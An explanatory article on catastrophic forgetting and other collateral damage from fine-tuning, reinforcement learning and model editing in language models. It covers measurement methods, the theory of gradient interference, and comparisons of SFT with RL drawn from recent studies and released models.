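# Collateral damage from changing a trained neural network: fine-tuning, model editing and self-modification

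## What counts as damage when a trained network is changed, and how is it measured?

Collateral damage is an unintended loss of ability or change in behaviour outside the target of a modification to a trained neural network. For example, a firm trains a general language model further on legal documents, and the model gets worse at answering in other languages. Or an engineer corrects one outdated fact, and the model's answer to a different question changes too. Researchers described the severe form as early as 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

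Almost all language models are changed after their first round of training and before they go into use, which risks damaging them. Developers teach them to follow instructions, refuse some requests, reason at length or write code, and customers often adapt them again. Each of these steps can break something that nobody thought to check. How much damage is found depends partly on what counts as damage, and comparing a model's test scores before and after a change is a poor way to measure it.

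### Weights, and what a language model does with them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and the largest models have up to trillions. To train the network, a program starts the weights at random values, has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This procedure is called gradient descent. Repeating it many times on a large amount of text is called pretraining. Afterward, the weights hold what the network has learned, such as spelling, French, the capital of Peru, and how to close a bracket in Python.

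Almost all current language models are transformers, which work roughly as follows. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that after "The capital of Peru is" the last position can draw on both "capital" and "Peru". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately by multiplying it with large grids of weights. Each step adds its result to the vector that came in. After the final layer, the network converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

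A network's knowledge about Peru shares weights with its other knowledge, and no weight is labelled with what it does. The weight matrices that help produce "Lima" also help produce many other words, so changing them to alter one answer also changes the computation behind others.

### Four ways of changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a network further on prompts paired with example answers that people or other models have written. For a prompt x and answer y, gradient descent raises the probability of y by minimising the sum, over the tokens of y, of −log p(next token of y, given x and the tokens of y so far). The most common use of SFT is instruction tuning, which turns a network that continues texts into one that answers requests.

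In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers instead of copying supplied ones. A scoring procedure rates them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. The score may come from a second model that has learned what people prefer, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. RL that uses such a program is called reasoning RL. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring and trains the model on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other.

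Knowledge editing targets a single stored fact. An engineer calculates a small change to one or a few weight matrices so that a prompt about that fact produces a new answer while, as far as the calculation can ensure, other prompts still produce their old answers.

The last way to change a trained network is to delete or rewrite its weights by hand, without any training. Someone who believes a certain component produces an unwanted behaviour sets its weights to zero, or works out new values and writes them in. In weight-space programming, an AI agent reads and rewrites the weights.

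In SFT and RL, the developer specifies the behaviour with little idea which weights will change, while an engineer who edits a model or rewrites it by hand chooses the weights to change but has little idea what else depends on them.

### Erased, hidden, or differently inclined

Suppose a model answers a question correctly before a change and wrongly afterwards. The information may be gone from the weights, so that no prompt can recover it and the model has to learn it again from data the developer may not have. Or the weights may still hold the information but the usual prompt no longer draws it out, in which case a better prompt may work without any retraining. A change can also leave abilities intact but shift the model's disposition, meaning what it does by default, such as making it refuse more often, write longer answers, or hedge where it used to answer definitely.

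A model can seem to have lost an ability when only the format of its answers has changed. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Models specialised in programming seemed to have forgotten a great deal when asked plain questions. But the outputs showed that some models had answered a question about a US president and then continued into code, while others had stored the right answer in a variable and printed the variable, where the scoring program could not find it. Most of the apparent loss disappeared once the researchers added a few worked examples to the prompt to show the format.

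Formatting errors seldom explain the whole drop in a score, though. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) reports a run in which a small model's accuracy on 512 arithmetic word problems fell from 78% to 20% after training on medical exam questions. The scoring program found no valid final number in 92 responses before the training and 303 after it, and counted all of these as wrong. The paper therefore does not attribute the fall to a loss of mathematical ability alone. Recalculating from these figures without the unreadable responses gives an accuracy of about 95% before training and about 48% after. This comparison is rough because the readable responses before and after training cover different sets of questions, but it suggests that something besides the format went wrong.

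A firmer test is to retrain the model briefly and check whether the lost performance returns. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a model learned one task and then another. Within 150 training steps on the new task, accuracy on the old one dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%. The experimenters then took the model at various points, trained it for a single pass on half of the old task's data, and tested it on the other half. If the retraining examples do not give away the answers in the other half, a model that had lost those answers would score close to zero, so a model that gets them right must have kept them. The paper concludes that the drop did not come from an actual loss of knowledge, and therefore calls the forgetting "spurious".

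That result doesn't show that forgotten abilities always survive in the network. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests whether they survive as fine-tuning continues, using an artificial grammar with rules at several levels. Fine-tuning suppresses some of the rules. The experimenters then train the network on the original grammar again and count the steps until it uses the suppressed rules at a rate of 0.45, against 0.5 in the grammar itself. The longer the fine-tuning has lasted, the more steps this takes. Up to a point, the network still relearns most of the suppressed rules much faster than a network that starts from random weights, so some trace of them must have survived. This advantage disappears after longer fine-tuning. The comparison is unreliable at the lowest level of the grammar, where a random network learns the rules within very few steps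 while the fine-tuned one must first undo the suppression, so slow relearning doesn't prove that a rule was erased.

I think these two experiments suggest that hiding and erasure are often stages of one process, and that an ability can go from hidden to erased without visibly changing a score that is already low. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) states that accuracy at a single moment in training is not enough to determine whether knowledge is erased or only hidden.

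Changes of disposition need other instruments. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, sort a model's behaviour into what it can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to an output format or to a commitment from earlier in the conversation. For the default behaviour they record how often the model complies with harmless, unsafe and incomplete requests, how much of the relevant matter it covers, whether it goes beyond what the request called for, and how wordy and hedged its answers are. One of their cases is an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after further training on legal data. Its score on a broad knowledge exam rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, which would have satisfied most people. Its robustness across languages fell by 16.4% and its measure of verbosity by 4.3%. (All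 of these are relative to the original model's score, so they are not percentage points.)

Only the verbosity figure concerns disposition, because Thede and colleagues class the languages as an ability. It is hard to say whether the shorter answers are damage, since a law firm, for example, might want them. The researchers therefore treat their figures as drift and hold that whether drift is harmful depends on the application. A lost fact can be checked against an answer key, but to judge a changed inclination, somebody has to state which behaviour was wanted, preferably before the training.

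### Counting answers one by one

Researchers usually measure damage by giving the model the same test before and after the change and comparing the average scores. This comparison can miss lost facts. If further training destroys a hundred correct answers and produces a hundred new ones, the average stays the same, but anyone who relied on the original hundred now gets wrong answers. Harmon and colleagues argue that recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Averages made more sense for the tasks on which researchers first studied forgetting, such as recognising cats, where it matters little which photographs the model gets right.

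Average accuracy can hide damage when gains on some questions offset losses on others. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 256 medical exam questions, in a single pass at a low learning rate. They tested it on four unrelated sets of 512 questions each, covering science, common sense and arithmetic. Averaged over two runs, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, or about 73 lost and 74 gained out of 2,048 questions per run. Average accuracy therefore rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

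The remedy is to follow each item. Every question falls into one of four groups, according to whether the answer was right or wrong before and after. Harmon and colleagues define forgetting, F, and what they call backward transfer, BT, as shares of all N questions:

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

The change in average accuracy is simply BT − F, which is why it can be zero when both are large.

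Counting in this way can overstate forgetting, because most tests of knowledge are multiple choice and a model that guesses will flip between right and wrong by chance. If a model knows nothing and guesses afresh each time on two-option questions, it will on average be right the first time and wrong the second on a quarter of them. F is then 0.25, although there was nothing to forget.

To remove this share, the authors assume that on each item the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Call the accuracy before the change A and the accuracy after it B. Wrong guesses then make up (k − 1)/k of all guesses, so a model with an error rate of 1 − A must also have made lucky guesses on

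(1 − A) / (k − 1)

of the questions. A flip from right to wrong by chance needs a lucky guess before and an error after. Treating the two as independent gives

F_chance = (1 − A) / (k − 1) × (1 − B)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative.

The chance share for gains is the same product. As long as neither figure reaches zero, the correction therefore lowers forgetting and backward transfer by the same amount and does not change the difference between them.

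For example, suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of the items going from right to wrong. The initial error rate of 20% implies lucky guesses on 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives a chance share of 2 percentage points, so corrected forgetting is 8 points. The paper gives "only about 6%" for this example, both in its first version of October 2025 and in the version published at ICLR 2026, but that figure is wrong because the paper's own formula gives 8.

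The correction's weak spot is its last factor, 1 − B, the error rate over all questions. Questions on which a model had to guess before training are likely to be hard for it afterwards too, so its error rate on those will be higher than average. For example, a model that always answers 60% of the questions correctly, guesses at random among four options on the other 40%, and is unchanged by training will score 70% both times. By chance alone, 0.40 × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5%, of its answers will go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 3 points, so it reports 4.5 points of forgetting where there was none. Real models also have a tendency that works in the opposite direction. When they guess, they often pick the same option each time, so fewer of their answers change than if they guessed evenly.

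Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a stricter one that counts an item only if two runs with different random seeds agree on it. They found that the two measures correlate highly across tests. This is good evidence that the corrected figure ranks tests and models properly, but weaker evidence about the size of the loss. I would not rely much on a corrected loss of three or four points unless running the same test twice on the unchanged model produces clearly fewer flips.

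Cho and colleagues prefer a simpler measure, Retention, which is the share of answers correct before a change that are still correct after it. In the example above, the model loses 10 of every 80 correct answers, so Retention is 87.5%. The loss is 10% of all questions but 12.5% of those the model had answered correctly, and the gap between these figures widens as starting accuracy falls. Cho and colleagues do not correct their reported Retention for guessing, and they caution that a change from a correct to an incorrect answer does not by itself establish that the underlying knowledge is erased. Harmon and colleagues give the same warning about their corrected figure, which may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge just as easily as a loss of it.

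Verbal labels for damage also can't be compared directly across papers, because the scales behind them may measure different things. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting on 10% to 20% of the items "moderate", while Thede and colleagues call a relative decline of 10% to 20% "major" and anything beyond that "catastrophic".

### What the tests leave out

All these measures detect changes only in the behaviour being tested. Thede and colleagues checked which kinds of behaviour thirteen earlier studies of forgetting in language models had examined. Nine had tested factual knowledge, and two had tested the model's willingness to answer. None had tested whether the model still used software tools correctly, kept its commitments over several turns of a conversation, cited its sources properly or wrote in the same style. Damage of those kinds could have occurred in all thirteen studies without affecting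 the results.

A test can also miss damage in an area it covers if the model was weak there before the change. Suppose the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. If its starting accuracy is A, it knew a share (kA − 1) / (k − 1) of the answers and cannot forget more than that. With four options and a starting accuracy of 28%, it knew only 4% of the answers, so a steady score is almost no evidence that the change did no damage in that area.

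Researchers have some ways to check for damage more broadly. Cho and colleagues hold out certain tests from both training and the choice of what to protect, so a good result on them is evidence about more than the protected tasks. Researchers who study knowledge editing check locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged, by asking the model a sample of unrelated questions. It is also possible to compare the model's full output probabilities before and after the change, which requires no answer key. The standard measure for this is KL divergence. But somebody still has to choose the prompts for each of these methods, and nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do.

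## Why does learning something new overwrite what a network already knew?

Psychologists came across the problem while testing neural networks as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9 until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the corresponding sums with 2 and kept testing it on the old ones. French reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) that correct answers to the old sums fell to 1%, and then to zero after 15 training trials on the new sums. People forget much more gradually. In an experiment French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly.

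Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found this overwriting in networks trained to reproduce their input. Such a network should reproduce a studied pattern more accurately than a new one, so the accuracy of its copy can be used to test recognition. When Ratcliff presented the patterns one after another, the network quickly lost those it had learned well. Further training did not steadily improve its ability to tell studied patterns from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

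According to the encyclopedia article *Catastrophic interference*, McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of units, lowering the learning rate, training longer on the old material and freezing some of the weights, but none of this reduced the forgetting enough. The network could learn the old and new material when it trained on both together, so a lack of capacity was not the cause. French traces the forgetting to the same property that lets networks generalise. Similar inputs activate many of the same units, so whatever a network learns about one input carries over to the others, whether or not it is true of them. Researchers can reduce this overlap, but some methods also make the network generalise worse.

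### One update, two tasks

Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on task B. Call its errors on the two tasks L_A and L_B. The gradients g_A and g_B list how fast each error rises as each weight increases. One step of gradient descent on task B changes the weights by −η g_B, where η is the step size, or learning rate. The effect on task A is approximately

change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_B · H_A g_B)

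The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Practising B also improves A if the dot product is positive, and makes A worse if it is negative. The sign depends on the network as well as the tasks. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) reports that, with a different architecture, learning some sums in McCloskey and Cohen's addition problem helps with others.

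The other term contains H_A, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply L_A curves in each direction. This term decides the outcome when the network has already learned A well, because near a minimum of L_A the gradient g_A is close to zero and the dot product nearly vanishes. At a minimum the curvature term is never negative, so a small step either leaves A unchanged or damages it. If the weights have moved by a total of Δ after many steps, the damage is about ½ (Δ · H_A Δ). It is zero for movement in directions where L_A is flat and grows with the square of the distance in the others. (Elastic weight consolidation, a method for preventing forgetting, penalises movement in the curved directions.)

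Overwriting can happen even in a network with two weights, whose output is the dot product of the weights and the input. With weights (1, 0), the network gives the correct output, 1, on the old input (1, 0). It must now learn to output 0 on a new input, (0.6, 0.8), where it currently outputs 0.6. The smallest sufficient change to the weights is to subtract 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which makes them (0.64, −0.48). The output on the new input is then 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, but the output on the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

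Changing only the second weight, to give (1, −0.75), also makes the new answer 0 and leaves the old answer at exactly 1. This update is longer than the other (0.75 against 0.6), but it moves along the direction in which L_A is flat. Gradient descent on the new example alone would never reach it, because the gradient always points along the input (0.6, 0.8). Training ends at (0.64, −0.48) instead, and the calculation doesn't use the old input at any point. Finding the harmless update requires information about what to preserve. Null-space editing supplies this by confining changes to directions in which a chosen set of old inputs has no component.

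According to the formula, halving the learning rate cuts the curvature damage of a single step to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps to learn the same thing, so the total movement may end up the same. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed error. Lowering the learning rate in the second stage reduced forgetting down to a certain point, below which it only increased the number of steps.

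### Why overlap is common in large networks

In the two-weight example, the old and new inputs have a dot product of 0.6, so they overlap a good deal. Even a network with billions of weights doesn't keep unrelated matters apart, and the usual explanation is superposition, the storage of many features in the same neurons. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a city, and the network represents it as a direction in the vectors that pass through its layers.

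Vectors of 4,096 numbers can point in at most 4,096 directions that are all at exact right angles to each other. A language model benefits from tracking far more features than that, and it can do so by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once.

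An update that changes the response to one feature also slightly changes the response to every feature whose direction overlaps with it. At an overlap of 0.016, the correction in the example would have moved the old answer by about 0.01 instead of 0.36. A single shift of that size rarely matters, but training on a narrow set of data updates the network in similar directions thousands of times. Related features, such as Spanish and Portuguese spelling, probably also overlap much more than random ones. This explanation fits the old results, but it is uncertain how much of the forgetting in large models it accounts for. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, still list a direct measurement of gradient interference between tasks as future work.

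Some networks do run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They compared two models of six million weights, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their outputs on text like their pretraining data, which is a form of replay. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit matters in practice. Still, the penalty made more difference in these experiments than model size did, so much of the forgetting happened in networks that could have avoided it.

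### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

If damage depends on the direction in which training moves the weights, two methods that teach the same skill can do different amounts of harm. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on four tasks. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and the robot-control model OpenVLA 7B on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

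A model that learns less usually forgets less, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with RL and SFT under different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at equal skill on the new task. With RL, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar skill only with substantial losses on earlier tasks, which were sharpest after training on mathematics.

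They looked for a quantity that would predict the loss under both methods and settled on the KL divergence between the model before training, π₀, and the model after it, π. For a prompt x it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = sum over answers y of π₀(y | x) × log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

averaged over prompts from the *new* task. No data from the old tasks is needed.

To test this thoroughly, the experimenters built a toy problem, ParityMNIST, in which a small network may give any even label to a handwritten even digit and any odd label to an odd one. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve of forgetting against KL fitted both SFT and RL, and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights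 had moved predicted forgetting much less well in the toy problem, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. This agrees with the two-weight example, where the longer update was the harmless one.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible KL, and used those for SFT. This "oracle" network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. RL therefore does not inherently protect against forgetting, and SFT can match or beat it when the labels are chosen this way.

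RL stays close to the original model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose any even label is correct for an even digit, and the original network gives 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.1, and odd labels otherwise. Removing the odd labels and rescaling the rest gives probabilities of 0.83 for 4 and 0.17 for 8, at a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If a teacher always writes 8, SFT moves the network towards a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30, although both networks would be perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models with right-or-wrong rewards, that RL converges to the perfectly accurate solution with the smallest divergence. Their proof and the figures above use KL(π ‖ π₀), the reverse of the divergence in their empirical law, but this version predicted forgetting almost as well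 in the toy problem (R² of 0.93).

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a related problem with imitation. In a simple model that classifies inputs with a single token, supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting even when every example is correct, because fitting the demonstrator's preference among equally good answers also shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

KL on the new task can predict forgetting without being the mechanism that causes it, though. In the two-weight example, both updates change the output on the new input from 0.6 to 0, so no measurement on the new task could distinguish them, but only one damages the old answer. KL on the new task can predict forgetting only if, in ordinary training, similar changes in output tend to come with similar amounts of interference elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic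 account of why larger shifts disrupt old knowledge. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also reports the correlation in models fine-tuned on arithmetic problems under many settings. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, though less in larger models.

### Rival explanations

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also find that RL causes less forgetting, but they attribute this to on-policy data, meaning answers produced by the current model. In their SFT runs, the model learned to imitate correct answers from a larger model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

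| Trained task (gain / loss) | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, RL | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the penalty that many RL programs include for moving away from the original model. Removing it changed little, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. They then tried to make SFT more like RL. Training on correct answers collected once from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it.

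In Chen and colleagues' experiments, KL clearly separated RL from SFT but poorly predicted which SFT runs would forget more. A one-billion-weight Llama model trained on general knowledge lost 34.6 points when it imitated its own earlier answers and 28.9 when it imitated the larger model's, although KL was lower in the first case (39.3 against 48.4). The same model lost 0.3 points with RL, at a KL of 4.1. Across all runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, though noise may have weakened it because KL was estimated from only 100 examples.

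The bad result from training on the model's own earlier answers is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that correct answers sampled from the original model follow the always-correct distribution nearest to that model. Yet training on them moved the model far away. Repeated passes over a finite set of answers can evidently pull a model well past the distribution the answers came from, and fresh sampling corrects for this as training proceeds.

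Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, that RL updates the weights selectively, though Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as learning from negative examples. In GRPO, the RL method that all three groups used, the model answers each question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ from the average and the weights don't change, whereas SFT adjusts the weights towards the supplied answer every time.

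To test the role of negative examples, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model only on its own correct answers and another on right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first model forgot roughly as little as with GRPO, and the second roughly as much as with SFT. This is strong evidence against negative examples as the cause of GRPO's lower forgetting. It is weaker evidence against selective updates as the cause, because a model trained only on its own correct answers also makes no update on questions it always gets wrong.

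Lai and colleagues trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in turn. By the end, its accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best on each task with SFT, but only 2.3 points with GRPO. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which complicates the comparison. GRPO also learned less on some tasks, reaching 41.3% on questions about pathology images, where SFT reached 62.2%.

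Two studies from May 2026 question whether the size of the change in output is the right thing to measure. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a behaviour. After science training, their RL model kept 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit, and their SFT model kept 52%. The RL model also forgot less, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. They conclude that KL alone does not fully predict forgetting.

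This is only a loose test of *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also studied a single model and started the RL run from the SFT model. They identified the circuits with chemistry questions, so the surviving heads may not be the ones that support other abilities. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch between output change and forgetting in a small experiment. Two models had drifted almost equally far by another measure of output change, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the other, which had learned from a teacher's corrections to its own answers, retained 95%.

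Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) most directly challenge the on-policy explanation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*. Because SFT and RL differ in several ways at once, the researchers used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. This let them change only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers. Average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. Which model wrote the answers made little difference, and in a finer comparison on arithmetic puzzles, the student usually forgot slightly less when the teacher wrote them.

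Part of RL's reputation may therefore come from gentler training settings. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also tried SFT at a lower learning rate and found that it forgot less but never reached the same skill on the new task, even with more passes over the data. The students in the distillation study did reach it with slow training, possibly because they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary SFT gives only one correct token at each position.

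## How much do language models lose in ordinary fine-tuning?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model that only continued texts, to follow instructions. GPT-3 first went through SFT on answers that contractors had written, and then through RL with scores from a second model, which had learned from the contractors' rankings. The contractors preferred the answers of the final model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But during RL the model got worse at several standard tests, a loss that the paper calls an "alignment tax".

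### The alignment tax

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for InstructGPT, which was also trained on pretraining text during RL.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RL | After RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
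| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RL did more harm here than the SFT before it on three of the four tests, whereas recent comparisons of the two methods usually find that SFT does more harm. Those comparisons mostly used a program that checks answers to assign rewards, while OpenAI rewarded responses that contractors were likely to prefer. Some of the loss may reflect a change in style. The first three tests are scored by how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer.

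To reduce the tax, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the quantity that RL maximises:

average of [reward − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model before RL. The β term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier answers to such prompts. The γ term rewards it for predicting ordinary text well. Setting γ to 27.8 reduced or eliminated most of the losses, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The extra text roughly doubled the training time.

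Strengthening the KL penalty, β, did not work as a substitute for mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its default on their smallest model and still could not fully restore the scores, while the reward fell considerably. KL divergence on the new task often predicts forgetting, but keeping it low was not enough to prevent forgetting here, probably because the penalty applies only to customers' prompts. Those prompts contain little French translation, while the pretraining text covers much more of what the model could do.

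Another remedy is to average the weights from before and after RL. Harmon and colleagues report that Lin and others found this to be the best compromise among the methods they tested in 2024. But when Harmon and colleagues merged pairs of newer models, this did not reliably reduce forgetting.

### Losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on current practice. They compared almost 30 released models on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subject areas. The table gives the share of all questions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, after correcting for guessing. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

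| Training step | Models | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, 3B to 32B | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ and three R1-Distill models, 7B to 32B | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
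| Reasoning training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| The same with much data, mixed subjects | OpenThinker, 7B to 32B | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| The same with much data, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |

In most of these cases the model lost between 3% and 13% of the answers and gained about as many or more. The largest gains were in mathematics, where the R1-Distill models and QwQ gained between 22% and 35%. Harmon and colleagues think that much of the improvement comes from better use of existing knowledge, which a base model often needs a carefully written prompt to produce. They conclude that training in stages doesn't automatically erode what a model learned in pretraining.

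Results for Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that had further RL, suggest how noisy these figures are. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, though Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it. The LIMO models' losses of 2.6% to 3.0% are therefore not far above what an almost unchanged model would show. Losses of 8% or 10% are probably real, though the noise may be greater for smaller models because they answer less consistently.

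The main exception the paper discusses is Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4% of the answers, although its starting model knew only about 50% of them. The researchers read its outputs and found that it often ignored the instructions in the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Its training included RL, so RL doesn't always prevent large losses. One of the R1-Distill models started from the same Qwen2.5-Math model and lost only 8.7%, so the starting model alone can't explain the loss.

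The appendix contains a worse case. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of the answers and gained 4.2%. It even did worse on multiple-choice mathematics, losing 17.1% and gaining 6.9%. A model trained on mathematics is unlikely to have forgotten that much of it, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. The code models had this problem too, and some gave a number where the test asked for a letter.

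Culture was the weakest category in most comparisons. After instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5 models lost 11.7% to 16.5% of the answers there, and Llama 3.1 lost 25.3%. The category consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The base models had worked examples in their prompts and the instruction-tuned ones did not, which may explain some of the loss. When both models had examples, as with further pretraining on code, the losses were between 8.8% and 11.7%. The missing examples can't explain everything, because OpenThinker3 lost 16.4% and gained 4.0% in this category when neither it nor its starting model had any. Cultural knowledge may well be more fragile than mathematics, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

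### Why experiments on forgetting find larger losses

Researchers who study forgetting usually train a model on one task after another, and they find much heavier losses. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of one to seven billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. They then tested the models on knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, none of which was a training task. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam, where guessing gives 25%. Its reasoning score fell from 58.7% to 40.4%, and its reading score from 41.4% to 27.6%.

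Commercial developers usually mix many kinds of task in their training data, but each stage of this experiment used only one kind and nothing from earlier stages, so no example reinforced the model's other abilities. Luo and colleagues tested a partial mix by adding 10,000 general instructions to the training data. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of the exam had fallen from 34.7% to 26.8% without the added instructions, but fell only to 30% with them. Among the released models, the OpenThinker models, whose data covered several subjects, also lost less than the models trained on code alone.

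A model's earlier training also affects how much it loses. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA that had already learned to follow a wide range of instructions. After fine-tuning on the same five tasks, its scores fell from 39.3% to 29.9% on the exam and from 60.1% to 53.7% on reasoning. LLaMA lost a good deal in the first task alone, probably in part because it was also learning to follow instructions, which Alpaca could already do.

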